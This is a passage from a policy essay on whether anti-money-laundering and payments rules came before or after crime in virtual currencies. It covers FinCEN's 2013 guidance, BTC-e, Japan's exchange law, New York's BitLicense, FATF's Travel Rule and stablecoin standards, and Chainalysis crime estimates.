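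Accounts differ on the evidence behind the FBI report. Digital Transactions reported that the FBI based its conclusions on cases involving other currencies, including e-gold and WebMoney, whereas the Berkeley Technology Law Journal described several Bitcoin incidents in the report. Most likely, the FBI had a handful of Bitcoin cases and needed the older cases to make a forecast. Either way, it did not yet regard Bitcoin crime as routine.

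Silk Road is the strongest evidence that cryptocurrency crime came before the 2013 guidance. Nicolas Christin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected the site's listings for several months in 2011 and 2012 and estimated sales at about $1.2 million a month. By the time the FBI shut the site in October 2013, more than 100,000 people had used it to trade over $200 million of drugs and other illegal goods, according to the DEA's *Ross Ulbricht, A/k/a “Dread Pirate Roberts,” Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2015). Prosecutors had first put sales at $1.2 billion, because they valued years of trade at the bitcoin price around the time of Ulbricht's arrest. The price of one bitcoin rose from $13 to $1,242 between January and November 2013, so dollar totals from that year depend heavily on which day's price is used.

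Selling drugs for bitcoins was routine by about the end of 2012. The guidance had little effect on Silk Road, which stayed open for another six months.

The guidance came very late for virtual currencies that a company controls. E-gold was popular with criminals by 2004, and Liberty Reserve had operated since about 2006. In May 2013, FinCEN used the special-measures power in the PATRIOT Act to propose cutting Liberty Reserve off from American banks. Under the guidance, Liberty Reserve counted as an administrator, and the separate firms that sold its currency to customers counted as exchangers.

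The guidance did come before the first large wave of bitcoin ransomware. CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded payment for the key, appeared in September 2013. Victims could pay in bitcoins or with prepaid vouchers, usually about $300. The Justice Department said the program had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014 and cited an estimate of $27 million in ransom payments in the first two months.

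Cryptocurrency crime grew far more after 2013. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that criminals transferred $21.4 billion in all cryptocurrencies in 2019, though one huge investment fraud in Asia inflated that figure. Shasky Calvery had estimated all Bitcoin transactions, legal and illegal, at about $8 billion for the year to October 2013, and thought even that might be too high.

| Crime | Routine by | The March 2013 guidance was |
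|---|---|---|
| Laundering through company-run currencies | 2004 | Reactive, by about nine years |
| Selling drugs for bitcoins | End of 2012 | Reactive, by a few months |
| Bitcoin ransomware | Late 2013 | Anticipatory, by about six months |
| Large-scale laundering through cryptocurrency exchanges | Between 2014 and 2017 | Anticipatory, by one to four years |

The last row deserves the most weight because exchanges are the businesses the guidance regulated. By that measure the guidance was anticipatory, though it came two years after first use. Silk Road's total sales were tiny compared with the $1.6 trillion in criminal proceeds that the United Nations estimated were available for laundering in 2009, and most of the crime that later passed through exchanges did not involve Silk Road. Someone who thinks Silk Road marks the start of the crime wave could still reasonably call the guidance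 reactive.

### Enforcement, quick and slow

In May 2013, within two months of the guidance, American investigators seized about $5 million from accounts that the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox used in the United States. They relied on section 1960, the licensing offence from the e-gold case. Mt. Gox registered with FinCEN at the end of June. May 2013 is therefore a fair enforcement date. The Bank Secrecy Act, by comparison, took fifteen years to change how banks handled cash.

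Prosecutors continued to use section 1960. In January 2014 they charged Charlie Shrem, who ran the New York exchange BitInstant, and Robert Faiella, who had resold bitcoins to Silk Road customers. Faiella argued that bitcoins were not money, but in August 2014 the judge held that they counted as "money" or "funds" under the statute. Both men pleaded guilty, and Shrem received a two-year prison sentence.

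FinCEN's own penalties took much longer:

| Date | Who paid or owed | Penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Ripple Labs, which sold the currency XRP, and a subsidiary | $700,000 | Sold XRP without registering or without an adequate AML programme |
| July 2017 | BTC-e, an exchange abroad, and its alleged operator, Alexander Vinnik | $110 million and $12 million | Served American customers without registering and handled the proceeds of ransomware, hacking and drug sales |
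| April 2019 | Eric Powers, a trader in California | $35,350 | Bought and sold bitcoins in person and online without registering or filing reports |
| November 2023 | Binance, the largest exchange | $3.4 billion | Served American customers without registering and failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions |

A sale by Ripple's subsidiary shows why FinCEN cared about customer checks. In September 2013 the subsidiary agreed to waive its identity form for a $250,000 sale after the customer, who had a felony conviction for dealing in explosives, objected that other sellers did not ask for one.

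Powers was much like Ben. He made more than 1,700 trades from late 2012 to 2014, over 200 of them for more than $10,000 in cash, and never filed a report. He was the first peer-to-peer trader FinCEN penalised, and the penalty came six years after the guidance and almost five years after he stopped trading. A small trader reading the guidance in 2014 had little sign that FinCEN would apply it to people working alone.

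The delay with BTC-e did more harm. The exchange opened in 2011, and customers could use it with little more than an email address. Researchers from Google and other institutions reported in July 2017 that criminals had used BTC-e to cash out about 95 percent of the ransom payments the researchers had traced. Ransomware gangs therefore had a large exchange that ignored the guidance for more than four years after it was issued. An early rule could make honest exchanges check their customers, but that did little to stop criminals who could choose a different exchange. Greek police arrested Vinnik in July 2017. He pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024 and returned to Russia in a prisoner swap in 2025.

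Some of the delay had good reasons. Investigators could do little until they found out who ran BTC-e and where its computers were, and prosecutors often wanted to make arrests before anyone announced a fine. FinCEN had about 340 employees, while its 2011 rule applied to an estimated 42,000 money services businesses, which the tax authorities examined on its behalf. CoinDesk's *Senate Bitcoin Hearing Discusses Legitimacy and Challenges of Virtual Currencies* reports that in November 2013 Shasky Calvery warned firms against leaving the country to escape regulation, because in the long term they would have nowhere to hide. She was largely right about the two big offshore exchanges, but BTC-e and Binance had each been in business for six years before they were penalized.

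### Japan after Mt. Gox

Mt. Gox filed for bankruptcy protection in Tokyo in February 2014, saying it had lost about 850,000 bitcoins, then worth nearly half a billion dollars. It later found about 200,000 of them. The company had been on FinCEN's register for eight months, but this did not protect its customers, because anti-money-laundering rules are meant to detect criminal money and do not require an exchange to keep deposits safe.

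Japan's parliament passed a law regulating cryptocurrency exchanges in May 2016, and it took effect in April 2017. Exchanges had to register with the Financial Services Agency, check customers' identities and keep customers' assets separate from their own. The law came more than two years after Mt. Gox collapsed, so it was reactive in that case.

In January 2018, nine months after Japan's law took effect, thieves took 523 million units of a currency called NEM, then worth about $530 million, from Coincheck, a Tokyo exchange. Coincheck had kept the coins in a wallet connected to the internet. Although the law came before the theft, Coincheck was not yet registered under it, because existing firms could go on trading while the agency considered their applications.

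The agency responded with inspections and orders to improve, and Coincheck repaid about 260,000 customers from its own funds. An amendment that took effect in May 2020 required exchanges to keep nearly all of their customers' coins offline. Thieves still took about $305 million in 2024 from another Japanese exchange, DMM Bitcoin, which also covered its customers' losses.

The best evidence that the Japanese rules helped comes from the collapse of FTX, an exchange based abroad, in November 2022. FTX had used customers' money for its own purposes. Customers of its Japanese subsidiary, which had kept their assets separate, could withdraw them from February 2023, while most other customers waited until 2025 for any payment. The law made exchanges much more likely to be able to repay their customers, though it did not stop thefts.

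### New York's licence

The law firm Orrick (2013) reported that senators at two hearings that November, after the guidance was issued, showed no wish to move quickly to new federal rules and did not want to inhibit innovation. States relied on their own licensing laws instead, but did not always apply them carefully. In May 2013, for example, California's regulator accused the Bitcoin Foundation of transmitting money without a licence, although it was a trade body rather than an exchange.

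New York created a special licence, the BitLicense, for firms that held, exchanged or issued virtual currency for New Yorkers. Its Department of Financial Services began an inquiry in August 2013, published a draft rule in July 2014 that drew more than 3,700 comments, and adopted the final rule in June 2015. Firms needed enough capital, AML controls, a cybersecurity programme, full reserves of the coins they held for customers, and approval for important new products. After the comments, the department clarified that the rule did not cover people who only wrote software.

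Critics objected that the licence would drive firms away, and in August 2015 Kraken, Bitfinex and several smaller firms stopped serving New York instead of applying. The application fee was only $5,000, but legal and compliance work cost far more. Two years later just three companies held the licence, including a subsidiary of Ripple, the first cryptocurrency firm FinCEN had penalised.

The department's supporters reply that some of the firms that left were not ready to look after other people's money. FTX is their strongest example. Its American arm had no New York licence and did not take customers there, so most New Yorkers were not exposed to its collapse. New York was also open to part of the industry, since the exchanges itBit and Gemini obtained trust charters in 2015, which let them operate without a BitLicense.

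Both sides have a point, and it is not clear from the evidence which effect was larger. The customers who avoided FTX are fairly easy to count, but nobody knows how many sound firms never opened in New York because of the cost. Regulators could have reduced that cost sooner by offering small firms an easier route to a licence, as New York did in 2020 with a conditional licence for firms that worked with an existing licensee.

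A licence did not guarantee good conduct either. Coinbase, which had held one since January 2017, agreed in January 2023 to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance, after the department found that it had let more than 100,000 alerts about possibly suspicious transactions pile up without review.

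## Did early global standards hold back crime in virtual assets?

BTC-e, the offshore exchange that ignored FinCEN's 2013 guidance, showed how easily customers could avoid one country's rules. FATF, which sets standards for more than 200 jurisdictions, was the natural body to close this gap. It published definitions of virtual currency in June 2014, when bitcoin crime was still small, but did not require countries to regulate the industry until October 2018.

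### Four steps in five years

| Date | What FATF did | What countries had to do |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Defined virtual currency and described its laundering risks | Nothing |
| June 2015 | Issued guidance on exchanges that swap virtual currency for ordinary money | Nothing, though the guidance encouraged them to regulate these exchanges |
| October 2018 | Amended Recommendation 15 to cover virtual assets | License or register the industry and supervise it |
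| June 2019 | Added an interpretive note to Recommendation 15 | Impose nearly all the duties of a bank, including the Travel Rule |

The 2015 guidance took much the same approach as FinCEN's, but governments could ignore it. The first step with any force was the amendment to Recommendation 15, which developed from FATF's one-sentence standard of 1996. The amendment introduced the term virtual asset service provider (VASP) for a business that exchanges virtual assets, transfers them, holds them for customers or provides financial services for the sale of new ones.

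Under the 2019 note, a VASP must identify one-off customers whose transactions exceed 1,000 dollars or euros, while the threshold for banks is 15,000. Countries may also ban VASPs. By 2026, 33 of the 144 countries that answered a question about bans in a FATF (2026) survey had banned them fully or partly.

In October 2020, FATF (2020) told the G20 that it had created "the first global binding standards for the cryptocurrency industry". The standards bind governments rather than exchanges, and only loosely, because FATF enforces them mainly by giving countries bad assessments and publicly listing those that fall short.

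Large-scale laundering through exchanges became routine sometime between 2014 and 2017, so the binding standard came two to five years later. The 2014 definitions came early, but they changed little by themselves.

### One transfer under the Travel Rule

American banks have followed a Travel Rule for wire transfers since 1996. They find it fairly easy because the message that moves the money also has room for the names of the sender and recipient. A blockchain, the public record behind most virtual assets, carries no names, so exchanges have to send them separately.

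Suppose Clara, who has an account at an exchange in Madrid, wants to send $5,000 in stablecoins to Deniz, who uses an exchange in Singapore. If both exchanges follow the rule, the transfer goes like this:

1. Clara gives her exchange Deniz's name and wallet address.
2. Her exchange works out which firm controls that address. No public directory lists them, so it may have to ask Clara or use tracing software.
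3. It sends the Singapore exchange Clara's name, her account number and another identifier, such as her home address, along with Deniz's name and wallet address.
4. The Singapore exchange checks that Deniz's name matches its own customer record. Both exchanges compare the names with sanctions lists.
5. Both keep the information, and police can ask either of them for it.

If Deniz's exchange is in a country without the rule, Clara's exchange can record the name she gives, but possibly nobody has checked who Deniz is. Deniz's exchange may also have no system for receiving the message, and sending Clara's home address to an unsupervised firm could put her at risk. Clara's exchange can refuse the payment and perhaps lose her to a less careful competitor, or it can take her word for who Deniz is. If Deniz sends money to Clara instead, it may arrive with no names at all. Regulators call this the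 "sunrise issue" because the rule takes effect in different countries at different times.

Clara could also get round the rule by moving the stablecoins to an unhosted wallet, which she would control herself with no firm in between, and from there to Deniz's exchange. Each exchange would know its own customer but see only an unhosted wallet on the other side, so it is possible that neither would hold both names. If Clara and Deniz both used unhosted wallets, the rule would not apply, because no firm would be involved.

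The travel rule can fail even at a licensed exchange. FATF describes offshore VASPs that pose as ordinary customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then run their own customers' business through those accounts. The licensed exchange passes on the account holder's name, so the next exchange doesn't learn whose money it is.

### How many countries apply the rule

FATF's surveys show a steady rise in the number of countries with Travel Rule laws:

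| Year | Countries with a Travel Rule law | Countries answering | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 90 | 39% |
| 2024 | 65 | 94 | 69% |
| 2025 | 85 | 117 | 73% |
| 2026 | 91 | 109 | 83% |

Part of the last increase came from a drop in the number of countries answering. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of countries with a law rose from 85 to 91, while the number answering fell from 117 to 109. If 117 countries had answered again, 91 laws would have made 78 percent instead of 83 percent. FATF also did not ask countries that were still deciding what to do about VASPs, and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in its network did not return the survey. The 91 countries with a law make up 44 percent of the whole network.

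Governments reported these answers themselves, and FATF did not verify them. Some were confusing, as when a few countries said they had inspected VASPs but had never licensed or registered one. Outside assessors have been less generous, finding that only 43 of the 149 countries they have assessed on virtual assets met or mostly met the requirement that includes the Travel Rule, though some of those assessments may predate recent laws.

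Enforcement is further behind. Seven years after FATF adopted the note, 36 of the 91 countries with a law had issued a finding or taken any other supervisory action over the Travel Rule.

Counting countries may exaggerate the problem, because most of the business is in relatively few of them. When it released the survey, FATF (2026) estimated that the jurisdictions it tracks most closely make up about 97 percent of the global market. However, some of them lack good rules, and an exchange in one of them can serve customers anywhere.

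### Libra and the report to the G20

In June 2019, the month FATF adopted its note, Facebook announced a stablecoin called Libra. A Geneva-based association of companies would run it and back it with bank deposits and government securities in several currencies. Facebook planned to build a wallet for it into Messenger and WhatsApp, which would have made it available to more than a billion people.

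Finance ministers and central bankers reacted within weeks, mostly out of concern for monetary policy, financial stability and privacy. That October the G20 asked FATF to examine the laundering risks, and FATF promised a report in 2020 (CoinDesk, 2019).

FATF (2020) put "so-called" before "stablecoin" throughout its report because it considered the word a marketing term. It examined the five largest existing stablecoins, including Tether and USD Coin, and two proposed ones, Libra and Gram, the latter from the messaging company Telegram.

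It argued, roughly, that criminals prefer virtual assets that are widely used and easy to exchange. It said unstable prices, complexity and lack of trust had kept ordinary people from paying with virtual assets, but a stable coin inside a familiar messaging app could remove all three obstacles. Many people might then pay one another directly from unhosted wallets, where none of the standards' checks applied. It said such payments had so far been limited because they were inconvenient and risky.

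FATF concluded that its 2019 standards already covered stablecoins and needed no amendment. Exchanges and firms that held coins for customers would have the usual duties. The body that designed and ran a coin would generally have them too, and its duties could begin before launch. FATF paid particular attention to this body because it could decide who had access to the coin and whether to allow unhosted wallets. Supervisors were to make sure that it had dealt with the risks before launch, since doing so afterwards would be harder.

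The report committed FATF to four actions:

- press all countries to put the 2019 standards into law;
- review the standards again by June 2021;
- write guidance on stablecoins and unhosted wallets;
- help national supervisors share information.

It also listed stronger measures for countries that considered the risk from unhosted wallets too high. They could refuse to license platforms that allowed transfers to such wallets, cap the size of those transfers, or require every payment to go through a regulated firm. FATF did not make any of these part of its standards.

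Libra never launched. PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and several other partners left in October 2019. In April 2020 the association published a more cautious plan, in which most of the coins would each be tied to a single currency, although it still allowed for unhosted wallets, according to City A.M.'s *The Financial Action Task Force’s latest mission… Global Stablecoins*. It hired Stuart Levey, who had run the US Treasury's work on terrorist financing, as chief executive, and renamed the project Diem. In January 2022 it sold its technology to Silvergate, a California bank, after concluding from talks with federal regulators that the project could not go ahead.

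FATF had little to do with that. The partners left before FATF published its report, and most opponents were worried about the power of a private currency rather than money laundering.

### The stablecoin criminals chose

Chainalysis estimates that stablecoins overtook bitcoin in illicit transactions in 2022. FATF had decided in October 2019 that its standards covered stablecoins, and it explained how in mid-2020. It thus extended an existing rule two to three years before the shift, which makes this the clearest case of early regulation in virtual assets.

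FATF correctly predicted which features would attract criminals. Its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) names stable prices and ease of exchange as two of the attractions, and calls direct payments between unhosted wallets a key vulnerability. FATF had also considered whether people would one day buy things with stablecoins without changing them into ordinary money. North Korean organisations have since used Tether in sales of military equipment and of copper for munitions.

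FATF was less successful at predicting which coin to worry about. It expected the danger to come mainly from large technology, telecommunications or financial companies, but criminals made the most use of Tether, which had existed since 2014. The forecasters of the 1990s had made a similar mistake when they studied Mondex and overlooked e-gold. FATF did examine Tether, but concluded that existing safeguards "have worked to mitigate" the risks of the coins then in use. That was a confident claim when the standards were only a year old and 25 of FATF's 39 members said they had put them into law.

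Another drawback of a rule that works best before launch is that it has the most influence over companies willing to wait for approval. Libra's backers spent two and a half years redesigning the coin to get regulators' permission and never launched it. Tether was already on the market and kept growing.

FATF's emphasis on the firm behind a coin was more useful. Stablecoin issuers often keep the power to block an address or destroy the coins in it, even when those coins have passed through many hands. Bitcoin has no issuer with this power. Governments have begun to require it by law, and the American GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires licensed issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze coins.

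Criminals have reacted to controls on virtual assets. Huione, a Cambodian financial group, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million stolen by North Korean hackers. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing. FATF directly links the launch to the freeze, and the sequence is close to Kane's dialectic.

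### The American proposal on unhosted wallets

FinCEN proposed rules for unhosted wallets in December 2020, a month before the first Trump administration left office. *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020) would have required banks and exchanges to verify a customer's identity and keep a record whenever the customer moved more than $3,000 to or from an unhosted wallet. Above $10,000 in a day, they would also have had to file a report with the other party's name and physical address. The same rules would have covered wallets hosted by firms in Burma, Iran and North Korea.

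FinCEN modelled the report on the one that banks file for large cash transactions, and included a ban on splitting transactions to stay under the reporting threshold. It cited FATF's advice that governments should have their tools "in place before they are needed". Its evidence included at least seventeen transfers of more than $10,000 each in 2017 and 2018 between American financial firms and the unhosted wallets of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

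The public had fifteen days to comment on the proposed rule, over Christmas and New Year. FinCEN argued that the matter was urgent and that delay would encourage people to move their assets out of regulated firms before the rule took effect. Coin Center (2021), a group that lobbies for cryptocurrency users, calculated that the period was really twelve days, six of them working days. The exchange Coinbase told FinCEN that "there is no emergency", according to The Block. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns on digital rights, asked for at least sixty days and warned that the rule threatened financial privacy.

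Coinbase had the stronger argument. FinCEN's own examples were two or three years old, and it had been meeting with the industry about cryptocurrency since May 2019, so it could have asked for comments much earlier.

The payments company Square objected to the substance of the proposal. It would have had to collect names and addresses from people who were not its customers, with no good way to check them. It also expected customers to avoid the requirement by moving to unhosted wallets or foreign services, where no American firm would see their payments. FinCEN had partly anticipated the first objection. It accepted that criminals would give false details, but thought that firms' efforts to catch them would produce useful leads.

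Square's second objection is harder to answer, because FATF had made a similar point six months earlier. If inconvenience deters people from using unhosted wallets, making regulated exchanges less convenient weakens that deterrent. FinCEN's best reply is that most people eventually want ordinary money, so they have to return to a regulated firm and identify themselves there. That reply becomes weaker as more people accept stablecoins as payment.

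In January 2021 FinCEN gave the public fifteen more days to comment on the basic reports and forty-five more on the rest, according to its *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2021). That notice extended the deadline again after the change of administration. Jerry Brito, Coin Center's director, had told CoinDesk (2021) that a final rule would probably face a court challenge, partly over the short comment period. FinCEN never issued a final rule, and the Treasury Department's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2024) lists the proposal as withdrawn on 12 April 2024.

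Like the "know your customer" proposal of 1998, it failed after many objections about privacy and cost. The European Union adopted a milder rule in 2023. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from an unhosted wallet, a European exchange must take steps to establish whether the customer controls that wallet.

### Where the crime figures come from

Chainalysis, an American company that traces virtual assets, estimated that illicit transactions came to $154 billion in 2025. Stablecoins made up 84 percent of that, or about $129 billion. The company put the illicit share of all transactions below 1 percent.

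The company starts with addresses it can tie to crime, such as those named in an indictment or used to collect a ransom. It then looks for other addresses with the same owner. If one bitcoin payment draws on several addresses, for example, the same person probably controls them all. Finally, it divides the total that the illicit addresses received during the year by the value of all transactions.

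This method misses some of the most ordinary laundering. A drug dealer who buys stablecoins with cash from sales looks like any other customer. The total is therefore a better measure of crimes that begin on the blockchain, such as hacking and ransomware, than of the proceeds of other crimes.

The figures also rise after publication, as investigators identify more addresses. FinCEN's 2020 proposal quoted an industry estimate of $10 billion for 2019, about 1 percent of all transactions. Chainalysis later raised its figure for that year to $21.4 billion, or about 2 percent of the same total. Its estimate for 2023 rose from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion in a year. The newest figure is therefore usually too low, and comparing it with older, revised ones tends to make crime appear to fall when it has not.

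Changes in the law also affect the total. Chainalysis attributed most of the increase in 2025 to sanctioned people and firms, including users of a new stablecoin tied to the rouble. In these cases, a payment counts as illicit because a government has put one of the parties on a sanctions list.

Chainalysis sells its software to exchanges, banks and governments, many of which need it to comply with AML rules. It clearly benefits if people believe that crime is serious and that tracing works. But some of its industry customers would like the illicit share to be small, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Comparing its results with those of its competitors doesn't settle much, because FATF found that tracing firms classify crimes differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

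In 2020, FinCEN compared the $10 billion figure for 2019 with the $119 billion in virtual-asset activity that firms had reported to it as suspicious in 2019, which it calculated was 11.9 percent of the whole market. But suspicion is not proof of a crime, and FinCEN admitted in a footnote that most of the $119 billion concerned earlier years. The 11.9 percent therefore means little, because it divides several years of suspicious activity by one year's transactions.

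### What the rules can be shown to have done

Illicit volume was about seven times higher in 2025 than in 2019, but the illicit share seems to have fallen by half or more, so whether the standards appear to have succeeded depends on the measure. Better controls at exchanges could explain the lower share, but so could rapid growth in ordinary trading or the fact that Chainalysis has not yet revised its 2025 figure.

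A better test would track illicit deposits at exchanges before and after they began to check identities, and compare them with deposits at exchanges that had not changed. A fall would be good evidence that the checks kept criminals away from those exchanges, but it would not show that less laundering took place, because the same criminals might have moved to the comparison group. Their move would raise deposits there and make the checks look more effective than they were. Comparing countries that adopted the Travel Rule in 2023 with those that waited until 2026 has the same flaw.

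Criminals use the parts of the market that the rules reach least. FATF reports that some offshore VASPs advise customers to disguise their location or give false information to open accounts. After stealing nearly $1.5 billion in February 2025, North Korean hackers moved the money through more than 125,000 wallets on the Ethereum blockchain. They often finish by changing stolen funds into Tether and selling it to informal brokers. They also use decentralised exchanges, which are programs that swap virtual assets automatically, often with no identity checks. FATF's standards cover such a platform if somebody controls it. Yet 132 of 142 countries had not identified any qualifying platform on their territory, and only two had licensed or registered any.

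These cases show where the money goes, but not how much of it moved because of the rules. Most of the countries best placed to measure the shift don't try. In the 2026 survey, 58 of 66 countries rated direct payments between unhosted wallets as high risk, but only 31 of 133 collected data on them. FATF tried to estimate these payments but gave up on a definitive figure because different companies' figures varied so much.

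The rules probably made laundering more expensive, so movement of this kind is not simply a failure. Breaking up payments, paying brokers and building a private stablecoin all take money and time, and criminals would hardly bother if regulated exchanges were as easy to use as BTC-e had been. Higher costs do not necessarily mean less crime, though, and the sums still passing through brokers suggest that many criminals can afford them.

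Nobody can know what would have happened without FATF's standards. Exchanges might have gone on opening accounts for anyone with an email address, in which case the standards prevented a great deal of crime. Or the United States, Japan and the European Union might have imposed much the same checks on their own, and banks might have refused to deal with exchanges that had none. Both are plausible, the second because Japan and the United States had acted before FATF did. In the second case, FATF's main contribution was to bring in countries that would otherwise have done nothing, where enforcement is also likely to be weakest.

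## What made foresight possible when it happened?

Five of the rules described so far came before the crimes they targeted became routine. Two, FATF's Recommendation 13 and the European E-Money Directive, covered products that hardly anyone used, and few criminals ever did either. The other three were later tested by real crimes: the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, FinCEN's 2013 guidance and FATF's extension of its standards to stablecoins.

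### The cases side by side

| Rule | Timing against routine crime | Form | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Fund Transfer Act, 1978 | 2–5 years before | Statute | Congress, after a commission's report | Banks bore much of the loss from card theft; scam victims had no protection |
| FATF's position on stablecoins, 2019–20 | 2–3 years before | Extension | FATF | Criminals adopted stablecoins anyway |
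| FinCEN's virtual-currency guidance, 2013 | 1–4 years before exchange laundering, months after drug sales | Extension | FinCEN | Some exchanges registered; BTC-e did not |
| FATF Recommendation 13, 1996 | Before a crime that never came | One-sentence standard | FATF | None visible |
| E-Money Directive, 2000 | Before a crime that never came | Detailed law | European Union | Few firms took licences |
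| Card-mailing ban and $50 cap, 1970 | 1–4 years after | Statute | Congress | Mailings stopped; issuers bore most losses |
| Japan's exchange law, 2016 | 2 years after Mt. Gox | Statute | Parliament | FTX's Japanese customers got their money early |
| FATF's virtual-asset standard, 2018 | 2–5 years after | Binding standard | FATF | Many new laws, little enforcement |
| FinCEN's unhosted-wallet proposal, 2020 | 2–3 years after its main examples | Draft regulation | FinCEN | Withdrawn |
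| Licensing law applied to e-gold, 2008 | At least 4 years after | Extension | Prosecutors and a judge | E-gold closed; some business moved abroad |
| Britain's compulsory scam refunds, 2024 | At least 7 years after | Regulator's rule | Payment Systems Regulator | Banks refund nearly all eligible losses |
| Bank Secrecy Act, 1970 | Years after | Statute | Congress | Little effect until 1985 |
| "Know your customer" proposal, 1998 | Decades after | Draft regulation | Four bank supervisors | Withdrawn |
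| PATRIOT Act, Title III, 2001 | Decades after | Statute | Congress | Shell banks lost their US accounts |

Two of the three tested early rules extended existing ones. FinCEN could issue its 2013 guidance without inviting public comment because American agencies are not required to do so when they interpret their own regulations. Both draft regulations in the table went out for comment and got no further. But skipping comment meant that nobody outside FinCEN had a formal chance to point out that the guidance misclassified bitcoin miners, and the agency took ten months to correct the error.

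### Six candidate conditions

Rules that describe an activity can apply to later inventions. FinCEN's 2011 definition of money transmission covered any value that substitutes for currency, which let the agency apply it to Bitcoin two years later. In 2019 FinCEN, judging its own work, called the definition and the guidance "exceptionally durable" and applied them to newer kinds of business. But the licensing law behind the e-gold case also described an activity, transferring funds for the public by any means, and prosecutors did not bring charges until e-gold was about ten years old. The 1978 Act covers transfers by telephone and computer, which few customers made at the time, so it reached later products. But its limits on the customer's losses apply only when someone else starts the transfer without authority, so they don't cover newer frauds in which customers make the transfer themselves.

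**An agency able to interpret old law.** FinCEN extended its rules to Bitcoin early, but for years it left unclear whether they covered e-gold. The agency and the statute were the same in both cases. By 2013, however, a judge had rejected e-gold's argument that only cash counted, and FinCEN had rewritten its definition. Those changes came late for e-gold, but they did much to make the early Bitcoin rule possible.

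All five early rules relied on an intermediary, putting duties on firms such as banks, issuers or exchanges. Payments between two unhosted wallets involve no such firm, and FATF described the danger in 2020 without adding a binding rule. Florida's 1967 card-crime law may be an exception, since it punished the thief directly and counts as early under one way of dating the thefts. Having an intermediary did not guarantee an early rule, however. E-gold recorded every transfer for years before anyone clearly told the company to check its customers.

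Lawmakers could sometimes act early because they expected a known crime to spread to a new technology. Congress had seen what thieves did with credit cards and expected the same with cash cards. The first data, in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Electronic Fund Transfer Fraud* of March 1985, suggest that Congress was right. Of the 1,216 potentially fraudulent cash-machine incidents in a sample from sixteen large banks, 957 were unauthorised withdrawals with a customer's card. Confidence tricks were also long known, but British regulators had no refund rule ready when instant transfers began in 2008. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, an essay on the science-policy blog Soft Machines, notes that pornography, gambling and loan sharking have tended to be the first to exploit new technology, but in the essay's own example regulators still acted only afterwards.

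**A commissioned study.** The National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers reported a year before the 1978 Act, when cash machines were in use but still scarce. The report missed its original deadline of October 1976, but Congress had extended that deadline in December 1975 by restarting the two years allowed from the appointment of a chairperson, according to the U.S. Code. RAND's exercises on digital cash were at least as imaginative, but they led to no American rule. Solicitor General Canada also studied the subject in *Electronic Money Laundering* (1998), which carries a notice that it represents no department's policy. One likely reason the commission had more influence is that Congress had told it to recommend laws.

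A conspicuous launch can prompt governments to act early. Facebook announced Libra in June 2019, and by October the G20 had asked FATF to look into stablecoins. But the mass mailing of credit cards was even more conspicuous, and Congress still took four years to act after the Chicago fiasco. A big launch can also draw attention to the wrong company, as Mondex's and Libra's did.

An intermediary and a familiar crime were present in all five early cases, so both may be necessary, but they were also present in most of the late ones. Broad wording and an agency free to interpret it seem to work together, mainly by making regulation faster. Studies and launches helped by getting officials' attention, but they were not necessary, since a scandal or a persistent senator can do the same.

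This is weak evidence. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and the table has only fourteen rows. The cases are not independent, since FATF or FinCEN acted in five of them and learned as they went. The cases were also nearly certain to involve an intermediary, because AML and payment law consist largely of duties on firms. Anyone judging whether a crime was "known" beforehand does so with hindsight. One disputed date could change the result. If Silk Road marks the start of cryptocurrency crime, the 2013 guidance was late, and broad wording would lose its best example.

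### Where each case stopped

A rule that arrives in time and works needs people who foresee the crime, people with the authority to act on the forecast, and people who enforce the rule. The cases failed at different steps.

Few of the failures came purely from a lack of foresight. The clearest case of one that did is Britain, where nobody published a full count of authorised push payment fraud until the network that carried most of it was nine years old. The drafters of the 1978 American law likewise did not provide for customers who would be tricked into paying. With e-gold and Tether, officials had described roughly the right danger but were watching other companies.

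More cases failed for lack of authority, meaning either legal power or political permission to use it. In 1998, bank supervisors had a finished text but gave way after a quarter of a million letters opposed it. The Treasury's bill of 2000 passed a House committee 31 to 1 but went no further. In 2016, Britain's payments regulator was told that banks lacked an incentive to act, but it declined to make them liable. In the e-gold case, it was unclear whether the law applied, though FinCEN could have settled the question.

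The Bank Secrecy Act stalled at enforcement. The Supreme Court upheld its record-keeping duties in 1974, as Vidan recounts, which defeated the banks' main constitutional objection, but examiners did not take the reporting rules seriously until more than ten years later. Enforcement of the 2013 guidance also stalled in the case of BTC-e, and enforcement of the Travel Rule has stalled in most countries.

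The caps on customers' losses needed the least enforcement because customers could refuse to pay the rest, though this right did little to protect them if the bank did not believe them. In the 1985 data, customers and banks shared the loss in 202 incidents. The customer lost $74 on average and the bank $365, and some banks did not collect everything the law allowed. In another 369 incidents the customer bore the whole loss, $255 on average, typically because the bank had rejected the claim. Some of those claims may have been false, and the data cover sixteen large banks, which do not represent the whole industry.

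### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty in 1980. While people can still change a technology easily, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

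Stablecoins and credit cards both suggest that regulators are more able to shape a product before it is in use. They could shape Libra before its launch but had much less influence over Tether. Many banks had already mailed credit cards to customers by the time Congress considered a ban.

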